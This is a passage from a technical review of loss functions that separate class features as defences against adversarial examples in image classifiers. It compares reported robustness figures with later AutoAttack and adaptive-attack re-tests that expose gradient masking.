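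Their ℓ2 results were also modest. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.17 to cause any error in the centre-loss network, compared with 0.07 for softmax cross-entropy. Both values are well below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

With a 110-layer network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step untargeted PGD rose to 31.4%, but AutoAttack later reduced this to zero. With softmax cross-entropy, accuracy under PGD stayed at 2.9%. Pang and colleagues inferred that their loss makes better use of deep networks. Their CIFAR-100 results are mixed, since the deeper network was more accurate under the targeted attack (23.7% against 15.1%) but less accurate under the untargeted one (16.5% against 21.9%).

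Tests with random changes avoid the problem of weak attacks because they involve no search. When Pang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel value, the network trained with the centre loss kept 69.3% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for the one trained with softmax cross-entropy. Under random rotations of up to 30 degrees, the accuracies were 87.2% and 83.5%. These gains may well be real, but adversarial risk depends on the worst change within the budget, and random changes are rarely close to the worst.

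Equal distances between all classes may also suit photographs poorly. In a two-dimensional plot of the 2018 network's features, cats and dogs lay close together, although the loss gave them centres as far apart as any other pair's. For CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, Pang and colleagues suggested placing 20 widely spaced group centres and then five class centres close around each. They also described an elastic version of the loss, which lets the centres move away from the simplex but adds a penalty when they do. They left testing both ideas to future work.

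### The Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss

Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond cross-entropy*, also used a simplex, but they specified the spread of each class as well as its centre. The network outputs one number per class, and the class with the largest output is the label. The target for frogs is a Gaussian centred at (70, 0, 0, …) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the target for cats is the same Gaussian centred at (0, 70, 0, …), and so on. Every pair of centres is 99 apart.

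For D classes, Ali and colleagues require the length of each class centre, divided by the spread, to exceed √(2D). This keeps a sample's typical distance from its own centre below half the distance between centres. A sample from a D-dimensional Gaussian with a spread of 1 typically lies √D from its centre, and centres of length μ at right angles are μ√2 apart. The ratio must exceed about 4.5 for ten classes and 14.1 for 100, so a ratio of 70 is well above both thresholds.

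The loss compares each class's statistics in a training batch with its target. Let m be the average of the class's outputs in the batch and S their covariance matrix, which records the spread in each direction. With a target spread of 1, the term for class i is

Lᵢ = ‖m − μᵢ‖² + tr(S) − log|S| − D.

This is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The first part grows as the class average moves away from its centre. The trace tr(S) is the sum of the variances, so it grows as the class spreads out. When the class collapses in any direction, the determinant |S| approaches zero and −log|S| grows. The loss from variance v in a single direction is v − 1 − log v, which is 0 at v = 1, 1.6 at v = 4 and 3.6 at v = 0.01. Unlike the centre loss, this loss therefore penalises a class for being too dense.

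A few pictures can lie far from their class centre without much changing the mean or variance, and these are the easiest to attack. Ali and colleagues therefore add 0.2 times the excess kurtosis to the loss. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardised outputs minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for heavier tails. As written, the term is negative for lighter tails, so it discourages outliers without enforcing a Gaussian shape. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, accuracy on unaltered pictures was 79.3% without the term and 83.0% with it.

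Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (2023) reported these ablations and results for a wider set of attacks in *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training*. They tried centre lengths from 5 to 300 and chose 70, which gave the highest accuracy on the test sets of CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. Choosing a setting on the test set slightly inflates the final accuracy, which Pang and colleagues avoided by using cross-validation.

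The loss depends on batch statistics, which are hard to estimate when a batch contains few pictures from each class. Batches of 200 pictures contain about 20 from each class of CIFAR-10 but only two from each class of CIFAR-100. Two pictures cannot determine a spread in 100 directions, so their covariance matrix has a determinant of zero, which makes the formula infinite. Training on CIFAR-100 therefore requires larger batches or a simplified version of the loss. On CIFAR-10, cutting the batch from 200 pictures to 50 lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 77.3%.

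On unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10, a larger network, Shake-Shake-96, reached 96.2% accuracy with the loss, compared with 95.8% with softmax cross-entropy. Fine-tuning a network already trained with cross-entropy raised this to 97.1%. The loss also increased relative separation, which Ali and colleagues measured by dividing the distance between samples of different classes by the distance between samples of the same class. This ratio rose from 2.7 to 9.2, and would have been about 22 if the outputs had matched their targets exactly. On MNIST it reached 18.5.

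The 2020 paper tested robustness with five-step PGD, a five-step targeted attack, and a 200-step attack that changes one pixel at a time. The 2023 paper added single-step attacks, DeepFool and SPSA. Under five-step PGD with ε = 0.04 or more, Ali and colleagues reported about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, while the other methods fell to chance level. They measured ε relative to the largest pixel value, so 0.04 is about ten brightness levels in a bright image.

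That figure is implausibly high. The best network on Bunzel's leaderboard reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, at a smaller budget. Five steps are also very few. In Pang and colleagues' own tests of their centre loss, increasing untargeted PGD from ten to 50 steps lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 24.8%.

Under SPSA at ε = 0.02, accuracy fell to about 57% for the Gaussian simplex network and about 20% for the cross-entropy network. If the Gaussian simplex network was the same one that scored 85% under PGD, then SPSA reduced its accuracy more than PGD did, with half the budget and no access to gradients, which is a classic symptom of gradient masking.

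The two papers also report different attack sizes. For CIFAR-10, ε ranges up to 0.006 in the 2020 paper and up to 0.06 in the 2023 paper. The ε for a plot of attacked MNIST features also changes, from 0.002 to 0.02. At ε = 0.006, an attacker can shift each value by at most one or two brightness steps, so high accuracy would be much less remarkable than at 0.06.

Ali and colleagues think their plots of attacked features explain the Gaussian simplex network's robustness. Under the targeted attack, the cross-entropy network's clusters moved onto the positions of other classes, while the Gaussian simplex network's clusters mostly stayed in place. A stronger attack might still move them. The 2023 paper did not use AutoAttack, which had been public for about three years.

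The Gaussian simplex loss was appealing in large part because it added little training time. Training on MNIST took 318 minutes with this loss, 312 with softmax cross-entropy and 687 with adversarial training.

### What each loss controls

| Loss | Distance between centres | Spread within a class | When the loss is lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax cross-entropy | learned | not controlled | leads grow without limit |
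| Max-Mahalanobis network | fixed at 14.9 | not controlled | leads grow without limit |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | fixed at 14.9 | pushed towards zero | all features lie at their centres |
| Gaussian simplex loss, without the kurtosis term | fixed at 99 | pushed towards 1 | class averages and spreads match the targets |

The distances of 14.9 and 99 cannot be compared directly, because each depends on the units of its feature space. The target ratio of distance to spread is 99 under the Gaussian simplex loss and as large as the network can achieve under the centre loss, so the centre loss is stricter by this measure.

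None of these losses limits the Lipschitz constant of the features, so even the centre loss can reach zero on every training picture however large that constant is. The centres are 14.9 apart, so a constant below 4.3 would protect any picture whose features lie at its class centre. AutoAttack fooled the network on every test picture, so if even one correctly labelled test picture had its features at its class centre, the constant must be at least 4.3.

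## Experiments with learned centres and compressed classes

Several other losses let the network learn its class centres along with its features, so similar classes can stay closer together than in a simplex. But learned centres can drift towards a single point, or move apart only because the network enlarges all its features, so a useful loss has to discourage both.

### Centre loss

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, in *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, give the rule that updates the centres in Wen and colleagues' centre loss. After each training batch, the frog centre c moves by

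α · Σ(f − c) / (1 + n),

where n is the number of frogs in the batch, the sum runs over their features f, and α is a step size. With α = 0.5 and 12 frogs, the centre moves 46% of the way to their average.

Enlarging all the features raises the centre loss, so the network has no incentive to separate its classes by spreading them.

Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018), in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, tested the centre loss, combined with softmax cross-entropy, as a defence. They plotted the two features of a small MNIST network, which covered several hundred units in each direction with softmax cross-entropy alone and fewer than 20 when the centre loss was added. The classes also formed tighter clusters relative to the gaps between them, though they judged this from the plots and did not measure density.

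They then trained five networks of each type on CIFAR-10. The table gives average accuracy under attack.

| Network | PGD, softmax only | PGD, with centre loss | Carlini–Wagner, softmax only | Carlini–Wagner, with centre loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 8.5% | 27.6% | 9.0% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.8% | 29.3% | 0.0% | 59.6% |
| DenseNet-40 | 0.3% | 23.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about one point or less. The gains under PGD are hard to interpret because the paper does not state the attack budget for CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner results also look unreliable. That attack usually has no fixed limit on the size of the change, yet it fooled ResNet-18 on fewer pictures than PGD did, so it must have missed some adversarial examples.

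The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD rose from 0.3% to 5.2%. Combined with adversarial training, the centre loss raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.5% to 66.1% under the attack used in training. But it lowered DenseNet-40's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.5% to 35.9%.

Mustafa and colleagues reported much lower accuracy with the centre loss. A ResNet-110 with the loss applied at three layers had only 6.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

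### The large-margin Gaussian mixture loss

Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, modelled the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud whose centre and spread the network learns. Let d be half the squared distance from a picture's features to a class centre, measured in units of that class's spread. The loss for a frog is

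L = −log p(frog) + λ(d_frog + ½ log|Λ_frog|),

where Λ_frog is a diagonal matrix of the frog class's variances and λ is a small weight, usually 0.1. Bayes' rule gives p(frog), as in the Max-Mahalanobis network.

To add a margin, Wan and colleagues multiply d_frog by 1 + α before calculating p(frog). Suppose the frog and cat centres are 6 apart and both classes have the same spread. Without a margin, a frog on the line between them counts as correct if it is less than 3 from the frog centre. This limit falls to 2.49 with α = 1, the value for MNIST, and to 2.80 with α = 0.3, the value for CIFAR-10. Wan and colleagues chose smaller values of α for datasets with more classes, because a large margin makes training harder.

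The network cannot satisfy this margin by enlarging the features, because the margin depends on the ratio of two distances. The second part of the loss also discourages spreading. If all variances are fixed at 1, this part equals the centre loss plus a constant. If the network learns the variances, multiplying all features, centres and spreads by ten adds 2.3λ to the loss for every feature. Dividing them all by ten subtracts the same amount without changing any label, so the loss can fall without the classes becoming denser relative to the gaps between them. Wan and colleagues show the clusters in plots but give no separate measure of density.

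The Gaussian mixture loss improved ordinary accuracy but barely helped against attacks. A ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 6.4% with softmax cross-entropy, 5.3% with the centre loss added and 5.0% with the Gaussian mixture loss. The next table gives error rates on MNIST under an attack that takes a single gradient step.

| Budget ε | Softmax | Softmax and centre loss | Gaussian mixture loss |
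| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 24.1% | 43.1% | 23.6% |
| 0.2 | 75.6% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| 0.3 | 84.9% | 85.5% | 81.6% |

At ε = 0.1, the centre loss nearly doubled the error rate. Wan and colleagues concluded that all three networks were vulnerable and proposed using the learned clouds to detect attacks instead. An altered picture may get the wrong label even though its features lie far from every class centre, in which case the program can refuse to classify it.

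They compared detectors by their equal error rate, where the share of missed attacks equals the share of false alarms. The rate was 37.7% for softmax cross-entropy, 10.2% for the centre loss and 3.1% for the Gaussian mixture loss. An attack that also moved the features towards the centre of a wrong class raised the rate for the Gaussian mixture loss only to 4.3%. But that attack also took a single step, and an attacker who takes many could move the features much closer to the wrong centre. *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, a 2020 follow-up, argues that the loss also improves robustness directly by making the feature space symmetric.

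### The prototype conformity loss

For a frog picture with features f, the prototype conformity loss of Mustafa and colleagues is

L = ‖f − w_y‖ − (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ ( ‖f − wⱼ‖ + ‖w_y − wⱼ‖ ),

where w_y is the learned frog centre, k is the number of classes, and the sum runs over the other centres wⱼ.

The first term pulls the features towards the frog centre. Because of the minus sign, the terms ‖f − wⱼ‖ push the features away from the other centres, and the terms ‖w_y − wⱼ‖ push the centres apart.

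In this formula, attraction always has a strength of 1, and the average repulsion, which could scatter a class if it were stronger than attraction, cannot exceed 1. The average repulsion is smaller when the other centres lie in different directions. For ten centres in a simplex arrangement, it is 0.75 at the frog centre, so the net force pulls a frog image back if it moves away from that centre. The loss therefore packs each class together relative to the gaps between classes, although scaling up all distances still lowers the loss without limit.

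The later journal paper squares all the distances, which removes this effect. The slope of the loss with respect to the features is then

2(w̄ − w_y),

where w̄ is the average of the other centres. The features f have cancelled out. Every frog gets the same push in the same direction, even if it is already at or beyond its centre, so the squared version does nothing directly to make a class denser. Both papers report the same main results despite the different formulas. They show compact clusters in two-dimensional plots but do not measure density.

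Mustafa and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 with softmax cross-entropy for 200 epochs (passes through the data), then added the prototype conformity loss and trained for another 300. They applied the added loss at three depths in the network, each with its own set of centres. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, slightly below 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered | One gradient step | Ten-step PGD |
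| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 90.80% | 21.4% | 0.01% |
| With prototype conformity loss | 90.45% | 67.7% | 27.2% |
| With the loss and PGD examples in training | 91.89% | 74.9% | 46.7% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD was 25.9% without adversarial examples in training and 36.1% with them.

They also varied the layers at which they applied the loss, without adversarial examples in training.

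| Layers with the loss | Unaltered | Ten-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1 | 74.3% | 0.01% |
| Layer 2 | 81.9% | 8.0% |
| Layer 3 | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| Layer 4 | 90.5% | 11.9% |
| Layer 5, the last before the classifier | 91.1% | 13.6% |
| Layers 4 and 5 | 90.6% | 20.7% |
| Layers 3, 4 and 5 | 90.5% | 27.2% |

Half of the reported robustness depends on separating the classes at earlier layers as well as the last. Forcing separation at the first layer lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 16 points and did not improve accuracy under PGD, probably because features so early in the network cannot distinguish frogs from cats.

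The journal paper compares prototype conformity loss with two others at the same layers. Contrastive loss pulls together pairs of pictures from the same class and pushes apart pairs from different classes. Triplet loss requires a picture to be closer to one of its own class than to one of another class. On CIFAR-10, contrastive and triplet loss gave 24.5% and 25.5% accuracy under PGD, close to the 27.2% for prototype conformity. On CIFAR-100, both gave only about 9%, against 25.9%. Judging by the reported times per epoch, prototype conformity training took about seven times as long as ordinary training, but little more than half as long as triplet training.

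Several of the results should have raised doubts. Adding adversarial examples to the training data raised accuracy on unaltered images, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it. The PGD attack used only ten steps. The original paper gives a step size of ε/10, which leaves the attack little room to change direction. The journal paper gives ε/4 but reports identical accuracies.

The loss also did worse than plain adversarial training on MNIST. In the journal paper's comparison at ε = 0.15, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 93.7% accuracy under PGD, while the prototype conformity network kept 80.2% with adversarial examples in training and 62.5% without. The original paper's MNIST comparison omitted Mądry and colleagues' method.

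Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking. Iterative attacks worked better than single-step attacks, larger perturbation budgets lowered accuracy, and attacks computed on another network worked less well than attacks computed on the network itself. An attack on both parts of the training loss lowered accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.1%. A network with masked gradients can pass all of these checks if every attack used gets stuck. When Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a network trained with this loss, its robust accuracy was 0.28%.

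A later paper, *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), also uses learned centres that attract and repel. Each class has a single learned vector that serves as both its centre and its row of weights in the final layer, and the network is trained on clean and attacked pictures together.

### Hyperspheres around each class

Mygdalis and Pitas (2022), in *Hyperspherical class prototypes for adversarial robustness*, give each class a hypersphere in the latent space. They train the network with a three-part objective: the features of a class should lie inside its hypersphere, close to its centre, and far from the centres of all other classes.

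Unlike an average distance, a boundary limits how far any single image can be from its class centre. But if the radius can grow with the features, the boundary alone cannot stop the class from spreading out. The pull towards the centre has to prevent this, and it competes with the push away from other centres, much as in the prototype conformity loss.

In *Exploiting One-Class Classification Optimization Objectives for Increasing Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Mygdalis and Pitas develop a method based on one-class classification, which describes each class by a boundary around its own samples. They report that the method significantly increased robustness to attacks with full access to the network and did not reduce ordinary accuracy.

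### Classes that look alike

Separation is harder when the classes are similar. In *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, Nakka and Salzmann (2020) studied networks that distinguish 200 bird species or 196 car models. When they attacked four photographs of black-footed albatrosses, one network labelled all four as a closely related albatross. It had based the labels for both species on the beak, which looks much the same in each. A second network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of a photograph with learned examples called prototypes, and some of its errors came from prototypes of background water.

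Nakka and Salzmann therefore separate only the parts of a picture that help identify it. Their network divides each photograph into a grid, typically 7 by 7, and computes a feature vector and an attention weight for every cell. It has ten prototypes per class. For each cell, the loss adds

a · (λ₁ · D_own − λ₂ · D_other),

where a is the attention weight, D_own is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and D_other is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. A beak with a high weight has a large effect, while water with a low weight has almost none. During training, the method also applies attention weights from other photographs, which in practice gathers most of the background into one prototype per class.

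The attraction weight λ₁ is 10 or 100, while the repulsion weight λ₂ is 0.08. Enlarging all distances therefore raises this loss unless a cell is at least 11 times closer to its own prototype than to the nearest prototype of another class. These weights discourage spreading much more strongly than equal weights would. Nakka and Salzmann plotted the prototypes of 12 bird species to show the separation, but they did not measure the density of the classes.

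Without any adversarial training, their network had an accuracy of 21.8% on the bird pictures under ten-step PGD at 8/255, and 80.4% on unaltered ones. A comparable network trained on single-step adversarial examples had 16.9% under the same attack and 54.9% on unaltered pictures. The table gives results for the car pictures. The transferred attack uses changes that fooled a separate network, so it doesn't need access to the gradients of the network under test.

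| Network | Unaltered | Ten-step PGD | Transferred attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention only | 91.2% | 6.9% | 12.5% |
| ProtoPNet | 84.5% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| With separation loss, attention output | 88.5% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| With separation loss, prototype output | 83.8% | 32.9% | 23.4% |

For both networks trained with the separation loss, the transferred attack worked better than PGD on the network itself. An attacker with full access could use the transferred changes, so the 32.9% overstates robust accuracy by at least 9.5 points. This pattern suggests gradient masking and does not appear in the two networks trained without the loss.

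### Latent point collapse

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2023), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, use no explicit class centres. They add a small linear layer before the classifier and penalise the size of its output z:

L = −log p(y) + γ‖z‖².

Softmax cross-entropy pushes the features outward to increase the lead of the correct class, while the penalty pulls them towards zero. Suppose there is one feature, z, and the frog score is z and the cat score is −z. With γ = 0.1, the loss for a frog is lowest at z = 1.06, and for a cat at z = −1.06. With γ = 1, these points move to 0.34 and −0.34.

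For fixed final weights, exactly one point minimises the loss for each class, because the penalty makes the loss strictly convex in z. All frog images therefore share a target, which they would not have under softmax cross-entropy alone. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli argue that the features of each class enter a shell around zero, with thickness proportional to 1/γ, and then converge to a point within it.

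The method cannot move the classes further apart by spreading out their features, because it penalises larger features more. In the example, a stronger penalty reduces the distance between the classes from 2.13 to 0.67. Separation can improve only relative to the spread within each class.

Training starts with γ = 0.01 and raises it by 5% per epoch until it reaches one million, after about 380 of the 800 epochs. When the extra layer has 64 outputs, each output settles near one of two opposite values, so each class gets something like a binary code. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli do not have a full explanation for this.

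Unlike the other groups, they measured how tightly the classes were packed. In the February 2025 version of their paper, the average within-class covariance on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.034 in an ordinary network to about 10⁻¹³ in theirs. Part of that drop comes from smaller features. Their separation ratio avoids the effect of feature size by dividing a sample's distance to the nearest other class's centre by its distance to its own class's centre. The table shows the average ratio and the smallest successful change that DeepFool found, as a fraction of the image's norm.

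| Network on CIFAR-10 | Separation ratio | Relative change needed | Unaltered accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.9 | 0.013 | 94.5% |
| ArcFace, which adds an angular margin | 5.5 | 0.019 | 94.6% |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 11.2 | 0.028 | 94.6% |
| Size penalty without the extra layer | 28 | 0.240 | 94.7% |
| Size penalty, 64 outputs | 299 | 0.586 | 95.0% |
| Size penalty, 16 outputs | 360 | 0.731 | 94.8% |

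According to the figures, robustness improved by a factor of 45 to 56, less than the two orders of magnitude or more that Sbailò and Ghiringhelli describe. On CIFAR-100 it improved by a factor of 26 to 32.

They also claim that the collapse gives the network a Lipschitz guarantee, because all its features lie close to zero. But they reverse the margin inequality, writing that the smallest successful change grows with the Lipschitz constant and shrinks as the margin grows. More importantly, keeping the features in a small region limits how far they can move but not how abruptly. If the frog and cat points are 0.67 apart, the features might change from one to the other over a pixel distance of 3, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.22, or over a distance of 0.03, which requires at least 22. Their measurements of the latent space do not include this constant.

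The robustness results rely on DeepFool alone, which is a poor test for a collapsed network. DeepFool treats the scores as linear around the current picture and estimates the distance to the boundary as the gap between two scores divided by the slope of that gap. If nearby pictures all map to almost the same point, the slope is close to zero and the estimate can be far too large. With a gap of 10 and a slope of 0.5, DeepFool would move the picture by 20, even if the scores change sharply a short distance away.

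The reported changes are implausibly large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical CIFAR-10 picture has an ℓ2 norm of about 30, so a relative change of 0.586 is about 17. Replacing the picture with a uniform patch of the dataset's average colour changes it by only about 14. The network gives that patch a single label, so the replacement would change the label of roughly nine pictures in ten, and DeepFool must have missed smaller changes that work. If the network receives pixel values centred on zero, the reported change is about 8, which is still 16 times the usual ℓ2 budget.

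Sbailò and Ghiringhelli found a correlation of 0.97 across all their networks on CIFAR-10 between the separation ratio and the size of the change DeepFool needed to fool a network, and they attribute the networks' robustness to the separation. Tighter classes could also produce this correlation by flattening the scores around each picture, which makes DeepFool overshoot without lowering the adversarial risk.

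## Re-tests with stronger attacks

Anyone can verify a successful attack by checking that the altered picture lies within the budget and gets the wrong label. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists near the picture or the attack missed it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because one working attack is enough to break a defence.

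### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Suppose the frog score leads the cat score by 10 when a picture is changed by anything up to 0.02, and the lead drops to −5 at 0.025. The usual budget of 8/255 (0.031) is large enough to change the label, but PGD has no direction to follow because the slope at the original picture is zero. If the lead instead fell steadily from 10 to −5 over the same distance, the network would be no more vulnerable at that budget, but PGD would break it easily.

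Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masking gradients. They broke six completely and one partly. Some of the seven used operations that have no gradient or are numerically unstable, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not mask gradients.

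The paper also lists signs of gradient masking. Four of them appear in the published results for separation losses.

| Warning sign | Example on a separation loss |
| --- | --- |
| A larger budget barely helps the attack | Max-Mahalanobis network (2018): 91.2%, 90.1% and 89.7% accuracy at ε = 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20 |
| One step works at least as well as many | The same network at ε = 0.20: 89.5% after one step, 89.7% after many |
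| Attacks without access to the gradients work better | Nakka and Salzmann's prototype network on cars: 23.4% under transferred changes, 32.9% under PGD |
| Attacks with no size limit still fail | Agarwal and colleagues' ResNet-18: 59.6% under the Carlini–Wagner attack |

The first row is the clearest example. Under another attack in the same paper, which changes only a few pixel values, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 91.8% over the same fivefold increase in the budget. The difference in the second row is too small to mean much on its own, but an attack with many steps should have worked far better than one with a single step.

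The 2020 version of the centre-loss paper showed subtler signs of overestimated robustness. At a budget of 16/255, Pang and colleagues measured 17.5% accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD and 13.4% under the targeted version. As in the 2018 results, the targeted attack lowered accuracy more, so the 17.5% figure was at least four points too high.

Accuracy under the gradient-free SPSA attack fell from 57% to 37% as the attack's sample size grew, approaching the accuracy under ten-step PGD. But the paper's own table shows that 50-step PGD lowered accuracy to 24.8%, so the ten-step figure overstated the network's robustness.

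### How AutoAttack avoids the common failures

Croce and Hein traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss that it usually maximises. The gradient of that loss with respect to the picture is

(p_y − 1)∇h_y + Σ p_i ∇h_i,

where h_i is the score of class i, p_i is its probability, y is the correct class and the sum runs over the other classes. When p_y is very close to 1, all the terms round to zero, as they probably did in the 2018 Max-Mahalanobis network.

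Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can make PGD ineffective without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD much stronger.

They therefore designed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

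DLR = −(h_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The DLR loss is −0.67 for scores of 3, 1 and 0 when the first class is correct. It is the same for scores of 300, 100 and 0, where the cross-entropy gradient would vanish. Enlarging a network's features, as layout C does, therefore doesn't stop an attack that uses this loss from finding a gradient.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

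- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when too few steps raise the loss, then resumes from the best point found so far.
- **APGD with a targeted DLR loss** aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that reaches a decision boundary.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes to square patches and uses only the network's scores, never its gradients.

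A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

### Results for the separation losses

The table gives accuracy on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. "Reported" is the figure Croce and Hein took from each original paper.

| Training | Unaltered | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
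| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 93.5% | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.00% |
| Prototype conformity loss | 89.2% | 32.3% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 33.9% | 0.28% |
| Centre loss with adversarial training | 80.9% | 55.0% | 57.1% | 43.5% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 43.48% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.04% |
| Triplet loss with adversarial training (Mao and colleagues) | 86.2% | 50.0% | 49.7% | 47.4% | 47.9% | 57.0% | 47.41% |

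For the first three networks, Croce and Hein tested the copies that the original authors had released, so errors in retraining cannot explain the drops.

The first row is a classic example of gradient masking. The two APGD attacks use the same search procedure, but the one with cross-entropy loss left 89.5% of pictures correctly classified, while the other left none. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, also did far better than the cross-entropy attack.

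The prototype conformity network failed for a partly different reason. Cross-entropy was a serviceable objective here, since APGD used it to lower accuracy to 8.2%. Mustafa and colleagues had used the same kind of objective but only ten steps of a fixed size, so their attack probably stopped well short of the worst change it could have found. (The 32.3% in the table is higher than the 27.2% in their own main results, which they measured at ε = 0.03.)

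Adding adversarial training to the centre loss preserved most of the robustness, but the reported robust accuracy still fell by 11.5 points in the re-test, compared with 3.0 for adversarial training alone. The two networks ended within 0.6 points of each other. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the centre-loss network was a ResNet-32 and the other a much larger WideResNet-34-10. Pang and colleagues had made a fairer comparison, using a ResNet-32 and the same type of adversarial training for both losses. They reported 55.0% with the centre loss and 53.9% with softmax cross-entropy. Since the 55.0% was 11.5 points too high, the 1.1-point gain is not reliable without the same re-test of the softmax network.

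Mao and colleagues' triplet-loss network fared better. It was 3.4 points more robust under all four attacks than the network in the row above it, which has the same architecture.

### Why the centre loss misled attackers

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences, including the centre loss. An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs for a particular defence. Nearly all the papers proposing these defences had included some adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of every defence.

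The centre-loss network's highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. This gap comes from the separation that the loss imposes between class centres. A class's score is minus the squared distance from the picture's features to the class's centre, and centres 14.9 apart have a squared distance of 222. A picture whose features lie at the frog centre gets a frog score of 0 and nine scores of −222. Each other class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁶, which is too small to store in standard single-precision arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

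Dividing the scores by a large constant lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. A harmless change of scale should not help an attacker, so at least part of the apparent robustness was an artefact.

Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy altogether. For each wrong class i, they moved the picture so as to minimise

‖Z(x) − μᵢ‖²,

the squared distance from its features to that class's centre. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031. The attack needed no new techniques, and the same simple rule that the network uses to choose a label told the attacker where to go.

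Tramèr and colleagues claim that the original tests of the 13 defences did not support the reported robustness, not that the ideas behind them are worthless. Before publication, they contacted the groups behind all 13 papers. One group did not reply, and the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### The authors' adaptive attacks

Pang and colleagues devoted a section of the centre-loss paper to adaptive attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues' statement that it had no analysis of them seems unfair. Pang and colleagues followed a published checklist for testing defences and attacked with objectives based on their own loss instead of cross-entropy. They also plotted the path of the attacked features in a two-dimensional version of the network, where the new objectives worked much better than cross-entropy.

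But their untargeted objective could push the features away from every boundary. Their appendix describes a better alternative:

‖z − μ_j‖² − ‖z − μ_y‖²,

where j is the strongest wrong class. This difference is negative exactly when the features are closer to the wrong centre than to the right one, so lowering it far enough always changes the label. The appendix calls this kind of objective the best choice for causing a wrong answer. Yet Pang and colleagues used it only in the Carlini–Wagner attack. For PGD and SPSA, which produced the headline accuracies, they used the weaker objective.

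Pang and colleagues' targeted attack is harder to fault. Like Tramèr and colleagues' attack, it minimised the squared distance to a wrong class's centre, but it left 26.6% of the pictures correctly classified. The results probably differed because Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class for each picture, so a picture counted as correctly classified only if all nine attempts failed. Pang and colleagues checked that extra steps made no difference, but that check could not reveal that a different target would have worked.

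### Current standards for evaluation

AutoAttack is now the usual starting point. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular response to a 2019 checklist, whose requirements are to use adaptive attacks, use several different kinds of attack and verify that each has converged. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it covers the last two requirements well but adaptive attacks less well.

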